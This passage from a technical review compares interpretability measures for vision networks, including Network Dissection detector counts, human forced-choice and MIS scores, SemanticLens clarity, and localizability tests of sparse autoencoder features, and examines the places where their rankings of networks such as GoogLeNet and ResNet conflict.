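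The MIS has the same weakness, and its formula shows why. The margin Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻) contains four average similarities, which one can regroup as

[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)] + [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)]

The first bracket measures how much better the right answer matches the strong references than the wrong answer does. The second measures how much better the wrong answer matches the weak references, which helps identify the right answer by elimination. In the worked example, the brackets are 0.20 and 0.15. If the strong references were useless, the first bracket would be zero, but the second alone would still give a probability of 0.72. Agreement between the MIS and human scores cannot reveal this problem, because elimination can raise both.

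Elimination is a valid strategy if the aim is only to predict activations, since people can use what they know about what a unit fails to respond to when they judge new images. But researchers usually want the score to show that people understand what activates a unit, and they can't tell from a raw accuracy of 80% how much came from that understanding and how much from elimination. They could report the two separately if every network had its own baseline, but so far only two of the nine do.

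### Asking where a feature is active

Colin and colleagues replace the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. In the first, *localizability*, participants point to where a feature is active in a new image. In the second, *semanticity*, they describe the feature in words.

In the new tasks, people also judge sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, because single units are often polysemantic. These features are directions in a layer's activations, learned so that only a few are active at once. The researchers studied the final representation of six vision transformers. Two learned to classify labelled images, and four are foundation models, which train on broad data for use in many tasks. To choose comparable features, the researchers ran the same 559 photographs through each network and took the three features that contributed most to its classification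 of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials and between about 500 and 1,300 different features per network. After quality checks, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people across both tasks.

Participants see a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. They see no weakly activating images. The heatmaps come from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes.

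In the localizability task, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be. The researchers make a heatmap for that photograph too and look up its value at the click. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a value no higher than this, and *p*_μ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 · *p* / *p*_μ, if *p* is below *p*_μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ), otherwise

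A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, a click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5 and a click on the coldest pixel scores close to 0. This scale adjusts for differences in the shape of heatmaps. For example, a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image scores 0.9 if the heat is spread evenly enough that half the pixels are below average, but only 0.75 if the heat is concentrated in a small area and 80% of pixels are below average.

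The researchers describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicking would not always average 0.5. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked, *p* is below *p*_μ with probability *p*_μ. The score averages 0.25 in that case and 0.75 otherwise. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 · *p*_μ, which is 0.5 for the even heatmap but 0.35 for the concentrated one, so the scale puts features that are active in a small area at a disadvantage.

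Even so, networks with more concentrated features did better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 between concentration and localizability across the six networks. Concentrated activation did not help in the nine-network study, but that study compared units within each network, while this one compares network averages. The tasks also differ. People in this study had to click on a target, and a small, distinct target gives them something definite to click on.

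Participants probably tend to click on the main object rather than at random, which may work well even for someone who has learned nothing from the references. The researchers chose features that helped the network classify the photograph, and these will often be active on the object shown. Running the task with uninformative references would show how much this strategy helps, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports no such control. The task also tests only whether people can locate a feature in a photograph that contains it, so someone could do well without being able to tell which photographs contain it.

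The heatmaps are another source of error, because they estimate which parts of an image affect a feature and different methods give different estimates. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, every network's score fell. The larger classifier, ViT-B, stayed first, but the smaller, ViT-S, dropped from second to fourth. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which is not statistically significant with only six networks.

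### Asking what a feature is

In the semanticity task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions in two ways. For *plausibility*, they cut a small square from each of the nine photographs around the point where the feature is most active. They then use CLIP, which can compare images with text, to measure how similar the description is to each square, and average the nine similarities. Scores range from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature average 0.19.

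For *agreement*, a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Low agreement suggests that the feature is ambiguous, but even when people agree, their interpretation could be wrong.

People's confidence was a poor guide to either score. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, yet these features ranked last of the six on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a bad substitute for testing whether they do.

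The two tasks gave similar results overall, with correlations of 0.84 between localizability and plausibility and 0.82 between localizability and agreement. One task is scored with heatmaps and the other by comparing text, so an error in either scoring method is unlikely to explain both correlations. However, the tasks share reference images and heatmaps, and the comparison covers only six networks.

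The plausibility score relies on an outside model, CLIP, to measure how well a description fits a picture. CLIP is also one of the six networks under study, so its scores might be biased towards descriptions of its own features. The researchers tried six other scoring models and found little sign of such bias. SigLIP, another network under study, came last even when it did the scoring. A deeper limit is that the score uses only places where the feature is strongly active, so it does not penalise a description for also fitting thousands of places where the feature is inactive.

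## Where the two rankings conflict and where they agree

GoogLeNet ranked third, behind ResNet, among the four architectures that Bau and colleagues compared by counting detectors, but first among the 835 networks that Zimmermann and colleagues compared by average MIS. The two rankings therefore disagree about whether ResNet is easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two kinds of measure also give opposite results on accuracy and on training, and some of their apparent agreement is weak.

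### The rankings side by side

| Measure | Units scored | A network's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector count (2017) | Last convolutional layer | Number of different concepts with a detector | ResNet > VGG > GoogLeNet > AlexNet |
| Human prediction accuracy (2023) | About 84 random units from many layers | Average share of correct answers | Nine networks, all near 80%, none better than GoogLeNet |
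| MIS (2024) | Every layer except the first and last | Average over units | GoogLeNet first of 835 with 0.908, the lowest about 0.80 |
| SemanticLens clarity (2025) | The layer before the output | Similarity of each unit's top-activating images | ResNets above vision transformers, weaker convolutional networks below stronger ones |
| Localizability and semanticity (2026) | Sparse autoencoder features from the final representation | Median over trials | Supervised transformer above four foundation models of the same size |

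The two rankings directly conflict on where GoogLeNet stands relative to VGG-16 and ResNet-152. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 are both on the list of 835 networks, so both must have a lower average MIS than GoogLeNet, but both have higher detector counts. The paper doesn't give their individual scores, so it's unclear which of the two has the higher MIS. AlexNet is not on the list.

The human study provides less evidence of a conflict. It did not include VGG or AlexNet, and its ResNets had 50 layers, whereas Bau and colleagues tested one with 152. The two rankings can therefore be compared only on GoogLeNet and ResNet, where the result was closer to a tie than a reversal. Zimmermann and colleagues found no network easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, but most of the differences were not significant. Correcting for elimination might also change the order, as it did for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

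GoogLeNet's lead on the MIS is also small. One version of a 34-layer ResNet averages 0.904, so GoogLeNet is at most 0.004 ahead of the runner-up. The averages of all the networks span about 0.11. By the 10-point standard that the researchers set for the human study, only networks near opposite ends of the MIS ranking differ enough to matter. The evidence that there has been no progress since GoogLeNet is therefore stronger than the evidence that GoogLeNet is the best.

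### A third ordering

SemanticLens, a set of tools for analysing units with the help of a large image model, produces another ordering. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* defines a unit's clarity as the average similarity between its top-activating images. The program first crops each image to the part that matters to the unit, then uses the image model to convert it into a list of numbers, *v*. For *n* images, the score is

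clarity = Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summed over all ordered pairs of different images

A unit whose top images all show the same thing scores close to 1. A second score, for polysemanticity, splits the images into two clusters and measures how different the clusters are. These scores, and one for the similarity between units, had correlations above 0.74 with the judgements of more than 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

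Clarity, like the MIS, depends on how similar a unit's top-activating images look. But clarity uses no weakly activating images, so ruling out images that resemble them cannot raise the score.

ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. The researchers suggest this is because a ResNet sets negative activations to zero, which makes it easier to link a high activation to one pattern. Transformers often lack this step, so their units can more easily carry several signals at once. The MIS results fit this finding, since ConvNeXt-B and the two versions of ViT-B/32 have the lowest average MIS of the nine networks in the human study.

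The two scores disagree about small convolutional networks. Smaller and less accurate ones tended to do worse on the SemanticLens measures. The researchers suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet-18 has too few units for its features, so more units become polysemantic. On the MIS, however, no network more accurate than the 34-layer ResNet scores higher than its 0.904.

The choice of layers may explain some of the disagreement. SemanticLens scores come from the layer just before the output. The average MIS tends to rise through most of a network and then drop in the last tenth, so a ranking based on late layers could differ from one based on the whole network. SemanticLens tested only ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers, so it cannot settle the dispute over GoogLeNet.

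### Accuracy

Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors in their last convolutional layer tended to be better at a new task, recognising 40 human actions in photographs. They trained a linear classifier on each network's output from that layer. They report a positive correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the number of detectors, but give no coefficient.

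The correlation may come largely from the difference between two clusters of networks, one trained with labels and one without. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, also goes against the correlation, since it had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places. Bau and colleagues suggest that a network needs the right concepts for the task as well as many of them.

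Another of their experiments shows that a network can lose most of its detectors and remain just as accurate. They randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. This removed 80% of the unique detectors. But the next layer can undo the rotation, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

Across the 835 networks, average MIS falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. Zimmermann and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of −0.5 and a Spearman correlation of −0.55, though the figure in the same paper gives −0.54 and −0.59. Accuracy therefore accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in MIS.

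For much of the range, the trade-off is slight. These three networks are among those with the best combinations of accuracy and MIS:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution with a transformer | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The first 12 points of accuracy gain lowered MIS by 0.007, and the next 7 lowered it by 0.037. A designer who wanted both could get most of the accuracy gain with almost no loss in MIS.

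The positive and negative correlations do not strictly contradict each other. Bau and colleagues measured how useful a layer was for a task the network had not been trained on, while the MIS study measured accuracy on ImageNet, which all the networks had been trained on, at least in the final stage. A network could become better at ImageNet and less useful for other tasks, or the reverse.

Smaller studies with human participants don't resolve the matter. In the nine-network study, ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no apparent relation to how well people predicted activations from photographs. For six vision transformers, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports correlations with ImageNet accuracy of −0.48 for both localizability and agreement, and −0.60 for plausibility. None is significant, and the researchers conclude that interpretability and task performance are largely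 independent. But with only six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. These estimates are about as large as the MIS correlation, so they are as consistent with a moderate trade-off as with no relation.

### Training

Bau and colleagues tracked the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes, and saw object and part detectors begin to emerge after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is about 2.6 million images, slightly more than one pass through the training set of 2.4 million. Their plot, which covers 2,400,000 steps, shows the number of detectors growing after that.

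Zimmermann and colleagues found a very different pattern for the MIS when they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The network's average MIS, calculated after each epoch, peaked at around 0.93 after the first and declined for the rest of training, while accuracy kept improving. By this measure, the network was easiest to interpret at roughly the stage when the AlexNet was only starting to form object detectors.

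The researchers' tentative explanation is that a network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its guesses. Blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. The network later replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognise. The top-activating images of a few units with especially large drops are consistent with this explanation. Most of the initial rise came from the later layers, and the early layers showed no improvement at first.

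Bau and colleagues looked for a similar progression, but units in their AlexNet did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. The two findings may still be compatible, because colours cover so much of Broden that a unit can hardly qualify as a colour detector. A late layer full of units that respond to colour could have a high MIS and almost no detectors. The networks and training images also differed, so a direct test would have to apply both measures to the same checkpoints.

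SemanticLens compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and found that the more extensively trained one had clearer units. That network had, for instance, a feature specific to the Komondor, a dog with a coat of long white cords, while the other used a mop-like feature to recognise both Komondors and mops. This seems to conflict with the decline in MIS, but SemanticLens compared two finished networks rather than two stages of one network's training, and looked only at their last layer before the output. People might also find it quite easy to predict when a mop-like feature is active.

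### Batch normalization

Batch normalization appears to go with lower interpretability on both measures. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell considerably. They suspect that putting all units on a similar scale makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from the units during training, much as they did deliberately in their rotation experiment. Units in batch normalization layers also have a slightly lower average MIS than units in convolutional layers, and the difference is statistically significant.

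However, the MIS result compares types of layer, not networks trained with and without the technique. The normalization step cannot cause the difference either. In a trained network, batch normalization multiplies a unit's output by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, the images stay in the same order. If it is negative, the order reverses, so the strongly and weakly activating images swap places. The MIS margin stays the same after the swap:

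[*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] + [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)]

These are the two brackets from the original formula in the opposite order. A unit therefore has the same MIS immediately before and after normalization, apart from any random variation in how the program assembles the trials. Something else must cause the gap between layer types, such as the two types occupying different positions in some networks. The researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training and saw no general difference between the two types in how scores changed.

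The 835 networks include four sizes of VGG, each with and without batch normalization, and comparing these versions would be a much better test. If Bau and colleagues are right about batch normalization's effect on training, and if the effect extends to predictability, the versions without it should have a higher MIS. The paper gives no separate scores for these networks.

### Training without labels

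The evidence that the two rankings agree is better for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels. Bau and colleagues tested ten self-supervised AlexNets, trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, predicting sounds from video frames and adding colour to black-and-white photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and training with scene labels from Places produced the largest number of unique detectors. The network that learned to add colour had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

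The tests of six vision transformers in 2026 point the same way. All the scores below are medians.

| Network | What it learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
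| SigLIP | Images with captions | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on all three scores. Only DINOv2 and DINOv3 are purely self-supervised, since CLIP and SigLIP also learn from text. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) likewise reports that self-supervised and foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones. It comes from the same research group and uses a very similar task, so it is not independent confirmation.

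The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the heatmaps used to score the clicks. With HSIC heatmaps instead of RISE, ViT-B's localizability is 0.738, compared with 0.724 for DINOv3 and 0.722 for CLIP. Its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 0.064 to 0.014. DINOv2 and SigLIP remain well behind, at 0.649 and 0.578.

Both comparisons may also favour supervised networks. Broden labels far more objects than textures, so a layer that mostly detects textures can match fewer distinct concepts. The 2026 tests used the features that contributed most to classifying ImageNet photographs. A network trained to classify objects probably has more features that correspond neatly to objects, while a self-supervised network's clearest features might be useful for other tasks.

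Results for CLIP are less consistent when researchers score single units. Among the nine networks from the human study, CLIP ResNet-50 is near the top on average MIS, but CLIP ViT-B/32 is at the bottom. Learning from captions therefore doesn't seem to make units harder to predict in every architecture.

### How far the comparison is like for like

None of these studies ran Network Dissection and a forced-choice test on the same units. SemanticLens came closest by comparing two ResNet-50s with a form of network dissection and measuring the clarity of their units, but clarity is not a direct test of whether people can predict activations.

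The networks differ even where their names match. Bau and colleagues trained some on ImageNet and others on Places, and found more detectors in those trained on Places. They suggest this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting objects helps a network classify scenes. A fair comparison with the MIS should therefore use only their ImageNet networks. Even then, the 835 networks include many versions of ResNet trained with different methods, so "ResNet" does not have a single MIS.

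The test images also differ. Broden contains many cluttered scenes with outlined objects, while the forced-choice tests use ImageNet photographs, which usually have one main subject. A unit that responds to lamps might be easy to identify from photographs of lamps but respond much less precisely to images of furnished rooms.

The choice of layers may matter most. Detector counts describe the last convolutional layer, where Bau and colleagues found the most object detectors. The MIS average covers nearly the whole network, and its drop in the last tenth suggests that late layers are not typical. Wide layers dominate this average, whereas the human study weighted layers equally. Width also affects detector counts, since a wider layer has more chances to match a new concept.

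A researcher could remove most of these differences with fairly little effort by running both automated measures on every unit in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. If GoogLeNet still came first on one measure and last on the other, differences in networks and layers could no longer explain the reversal.

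## Strong activations versus the whole activation range

Network Dissection and the forced-choice tests both use a small part of a unit's activation range. Network Dissection uses the strongest 0.5% of activations, and the forced-choice tests use a few hundred images from each end of the range. If a unit behaved differently in between, neither measure would show it.

A unit can easily look more selective at the top of its activation range than it is overall. For example, a unit might add up the evidence for orange patches, black lines and white dots. Monarch butterflies have all three, so they fill the list of top-activating images. Tigers, traffic cones and other butterflies have only one or two, so they activate the unit less. Anyone who looked only at the top images would call the unit a monarch detector.

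### A monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues analysed 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit, fc6.1199, looks like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of its 60 top-activating photographs show monarchs. But the dataset's 1,241 monarchs are spread over the unit's entire range, from 0 to 95, with an average activation of about 39. The unit outputs exactly zero for 72 of them.

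Precision and recall can be calculated over whole images instead of pixels. Precision is then the share of images above an activation threshold that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images that are above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that are above it. With the threshold set just below the activation of the 60th-ranked photograph, the unit's precision is 59/60, or 98%, and its recall is 59/1,241, or 4.8%.

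That recall is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because only 60 photographs can pass this threshold. Even a perfect monarch detector would have a recall of 4.8%. A better test is to measure the percentage of images in a class that activate a unit more than every image outside the class. A perfect detector would score 100%, but the best unit that Gale and colleagues found, another monarch unit, scored 8%. This test is also harsh, because a single odd photograph from outside the class can greatly lower the score.

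The researchers also looked for the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else. They maximised informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate and runs from 0 for a useless unit to 1 for a perfect one. Unit fc6.1199 reached 0.82, a good score, yet they report that more than 99% of the photographs above this threshold were not monarchs.

Both figures can be roughly right because monarchs are rare. Let *r* be the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of all images that belong to the class. Then

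precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

Since 72 monarchs have an activation of zero, recall cannot exceed 94.2% at any threshold above zero. At an informedness of 0.82, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 12.2%, which is still about 88,000 of the other 720,295 photographs.

| | Threshold at the top 60 | Threshold with the highest informedness |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs above it | 59 | up to 1,169 |
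| Other photographs above it | 1 | up to about 88,000 |
| Recall | 4.8% | up to 94% |
| Precision | 98% | about 1% |

(On these figures, false alarms make up at most 98.7% of the photographs above the threshold, slightly less than reported.) The low precision reflects the dataset as much as the unit, because monarchs are only 0.17% of the dataset. If they were half of it, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 89%.

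The paper's wording makes the unit look even worse. Its methods section defines the false-alarm rate in the usual way, as a share of the images outside the class, but the 99% in its results is a share of the images above the threshold. A reader who applied that definition to the 99% would think the unit responds to almost everything, when it is inactive for 83% of the photographs.

The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of other images correctly rejected) of 85.6%. The monarch unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, so it does better than the airplane unit on the measure that supporters of object detectors use. The two groups disagree more about what should be called a "detector" than about how units behave, and Gale and colleagues concede that this is partly a matter of terminology.

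More generally, they found that a unit's strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest of its range. Across the AlexNet units, the correlation between informedness and precision among the top 100 images was only 0.15. Averaging over the whole range can mislead too. One popular index takes the difference between a unit's average activation for a class and its average for everything else, then divides it by the sum of the two averages. A unit in the second fully connected layer scored 0.94 out of 1 on this index, but only 11 of its top 100 images belonged to the class. When a unit is inactive for most images, its average for everything else is close to zero, so even a modest response to one class produces a high score.

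Even at the top of the activation range, different methods can lead to different interpretations of a unit. In another experiment, people looked at panels of synthetic images made to activate a unit strongly and said whether they saw a common object. Only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer had panels in which at least 80% of viewers saw one. For those units, the object viewers named matched the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

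### Units labelled "bus"

Gale and colleagues tested all 49 units that Zhou and colleagues had identified as bus detectors in the same networks, including the three with the highest scores. They recorded each unit's response to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes. These four units show the range of results.

| Network and training data | IoU for "bus" | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other images | Buses among the top 100 |
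|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |

All 49 units had a higher average activation for buses than for other images, but none had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images. The third unit in the table has the highest IoU of the bus units in its network, yet it has no buses in its top 100. Buses activate it moderately and something else activates it most, which is the opposite of the monarch unit's pattern.

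Units with a higher IoU are more likely to favour buses, but IoU is a poor guide to any particular unit. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the 12 units with an IoU of at least 0.07 averaged 23 buses in their top 100, while the other 13 averaged 5, compared with 0.3 expected by chance.

A defender of Network Dissection could reply that this test is unfair. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if it shows several things. If a unit responds to a bus in a photograph labeled "traffic light", Network Dissection credits it for marking the right pixels, but a test based on ImageNet labels counts the response as a false alarm. ImageNet's three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus) also leave out coaches and double-deckers.

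This probably explains some of the false alarms, but it cannot explain misses such as the 72 monarchs with zero activation. It doesn't fully justify the bus labels either. Gale and colleagues also checked the four example pictures that the Network Dissection project displays online for each unit, which don't depend on ImageNet's labels. For 20 of the 49 units, including the one with no buses in its top 100, none of the four pictures contained a bus.

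### Harder forced-choice tests

People's predictions also get worse away from the extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on ResNet-50 and the CLIP version of ResNet-50, keeping the same reference images but taking the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations. About 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs activate a unit more strongly than its 99th percentile, whereas the standard queries come from the top 200. The weaker query image was presumably taken from equally far above the bottom, so even the hardest version, at the 85th percentile, left out the middle 70% of the range.

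With photographs as references, participants' accuracy fell sharply at the first step and kept falling. With synthetic references, which the researchers tried only at the first step, accuracy was close to chance.

Almost every unit became harder to predict, but scores fell much more for some units than for others, and a unit's score on the standard test poorly predicted the size of its drop. Some units that people predicted well at the extremes became difficult to predict at the 99th percentile. By mistake, the researchers tested only 63 of the 80 units at every level of difficulty, but the result was similar when they analysed those 63 alone.

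The researchers considered whether the harder test was fair. If a unit's activations formed separate clusters, references from the top cluster might be irrelevant to queries from a lower one. They plotted the activations of 15 units, found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, and concluded that a unit probably does much the same thing at higher and lower activations. This is weak evidence, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not in the harder test, and a smooth distribution can still contain quite different kinds of image at different activation levels.

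Other directions in a layer's activations have the same problem as single units. Klindt and colleagues ran an automated forced-choice test on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images. Directions they found by clustering the layer's activations were easier to predict than single units at every level of difficulty, but accuracy fell for both as the queries became less extreme.

The drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. The unit may respond to fainter or less complete versions of the same feature, which are harder for people to spot, or to something else that the reference images don't show. Researchers cannot distinguish the two using accuracy scores alone, so they have to examine what produces the weaker activations.

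### What produces weaker activations

Curve units in GoogLeNet are the best example of the first explanation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied one of these units across its whole activation range, including the negative values that the network normally sets to zero. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. The researchers had drawn equal numbers of patches from each band of activation so that rare strong activations would be well represented.

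The labels followed the activations closely. Weaker activations came from imperfect or slightly rotated curves, as Olah and colleagues had seen. Patches with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no curve at all. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle. Someone who understood this unit's strongest activations could therefore predict the rest of its range quite well.

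Even so, the unit would score poorly on some of Gale and colleagues' measures. It is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so most of the patches counted as curves would be among the many for which it is weak or silent. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, and therefore decline to report precision and recall. Suppose the unit is silent for 89,000 of 100,000 patches and the labeller wrongly labels 1% of them as curves. That alone would create 890 apparent misses, which could easily outnumber the strong activations.

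The researchers prefer to weight each activation by its size as well as its frequency, which gives each kind of image a share of the unit's total output. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output, and the researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they visualised which parts of a patch had activated the unit, they often found a subtle curve that the labeller had missed. This supports their view but also makes it hard to refute, because any apparent counterexample could turn out to be a curve that nobody noticed. The labelling also covers only one unit and was done by one of the researchers.

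Other units fit the second explanation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit in the last block of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Nine top-activating photographs of skiers would not help anyone choose between two pictures without snow. Another unit in the same block responds to birds across its whole activation range, but to different types at different levels.

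La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for such changes systematically. They extended a version of Network Dissection that matches units to short logical formulas, such as "street OR bridge", rather than single concepts. Their program sorts a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, it finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. They applied it mainly to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places.

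The lowest activation range usually had no specific meaning. In 93% of units, its formula was generic, typically a list of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". The program produced the same kind of formula for untrained networks. The share of units with generic formulas fell to 37% in the second range and almost to zero in the top three. In those higher ranges, many units became more specific as activation rose, moving from general things such as buildings or sky to particular objects. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

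The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study, which examined only the highest activations, found 31%. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective. The comparison is also uneven, because five formulas contain more concepts than one formula does, which gives more chances to find an unrelated pair.

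IoU is unreliable for comparing ranges. It averaged 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, although the lowest range had almost no specific meaning. Large colour areas overlap easily with a region that covers much of the image. Lowering the threshold in the original procedure likewise produced more colour labels and fewer object labels, so the detectors found in a layer depend partly on Network Dissection's choice of a 0.5% threshold.

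### Whether weaker activations matter to the network

Judging units by their strong activations would make sense if weak activations had no effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng tested whether weak activations matter in ResNet-50 by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each ImageNet validation photograph. They then added up the changes, starting with the photographs that activated the unit most.

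| Photographs included, from the highest activation down | Share of the unit's total effect, all layers | Share in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

Strong activations have a larger effect per image, with the top 0.2% accounting for more than seven times their proportional share of the total effect, but that is still very little of the total. The calculation may exaggerate the importance of the lower range because it adds up the size of every change, whether the change helps or harms the network. Many tiny changes with no consistent function could add up to a large share.

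La Rosa and colleagues found something similar when they removed one of five activation ranges at a time. Removing the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and removing any of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. The lower ranges presumably contain many more activations, so each activation in them has less influence, but the network still seems to use them.

Descriptions based on top-activating images can miss much of what a unit does. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspect that such descriptions are often too specific to fit weaker activations.

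### Whether the range explains the reversed order

The standard human test and the MIS cover even less of each unit's activation range than Network Dissection does, so Network Dissection's narrow coverage is not a good explanation for the conflicting rankings. Both kinds of measure can therefore overrate a unit that is consistent only at the extremes of its range.

The choice of activation range could reverse the order of two networks only if it affected them differently, and nobody has shown that it does. The harder tests with people covered only two versions of ResNet-50, not GoogLeNet. Bau and colleagues checked that their ranking held when they changed the IoU cut-off, but this is separate from the 0.5% activation threshold.

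La Rosa and colleagues warn that a layer might look uninterpretable at high activations but interpretable at lower ones. Their figures show little sign that the ranking of networks reverses in this way. When both were trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 had a higher average IoU than VGG-16 in four of the five activation ranges and was only 0.01 behind in the other. This comparison covers just 50 units per network, leaves out GoogLeNet and uses a score that generic colour labels can raise.

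A direct test would calculate the MIS for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 with query images from the 99th percentile and below. If GoogLeNet lost its lead, the choice of range would at least partly explain the reversed order. The evidence so far shows that both measures give little information about most of a unit's activations, but it doesn't show that this is why their results differ.

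## Units that respond to several unrelated things

A unit's strongest activations may come from unrelated things, like the cat faces and car fronts that activate one unit in GoogLeNet. Most measures of interpretability penalize such polysemantic units only lightly, some more lightly than others. A network with many of these units could therefore score well on one measure and badly on another.

### One label per unit

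Network Dissection keeps only a unit's best label, so it can count the GoogLeNet unit that marks both horses and dogs as a detector for only one of them. Bau and colleagues say this unit generalises, which is plausible, since both are four-legged animals. But the procedure would also give a single label to a unit that marked horses and car wheels.

Responding to a second concept can lower a unit's IoU with the first. Suppose horses and dogs each cover 0.5% of pixels, and the unit's region, also 0.5%, lies half on horses and half on dogs. Its overlap with dogs is 0.25% and the combined area is 0.75%, so the IoU is 0.33. A region that covered exactly the dogs would score 1. If a region of this size is split evenly between *m* concepts of the same size and lies entirely on them, its IoU with each is 1 / (2*m* − 1). This stays above the 0.04 threshold for up to 12 concepts, so a unit could respond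 to a dozen unrelated things and still count as a detector for one of them.

Real units are much less precise, and a second meaning can make them lose their label. If only 15% of a unit's region lay on dogs, its IoU would be 0.08. Splitting that overlap evenly between dogs and horses would reduce the score to 0.039, just below the cut-off. Network Dissection therefore penalises polysemantic units unevenly, because a second meaning removes the label only from weaker units.

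Bau and colleagues also had crowd workers check their labels. The workers saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions, so a label could pass this check too even if a few regions showed something unrelated. For the interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people.

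### Labels that combine concepts

One remedy is to allow more complex labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the worked example, "horse OR dog" covers 1% of pixels and contains the unit's whole region, so the IoU rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

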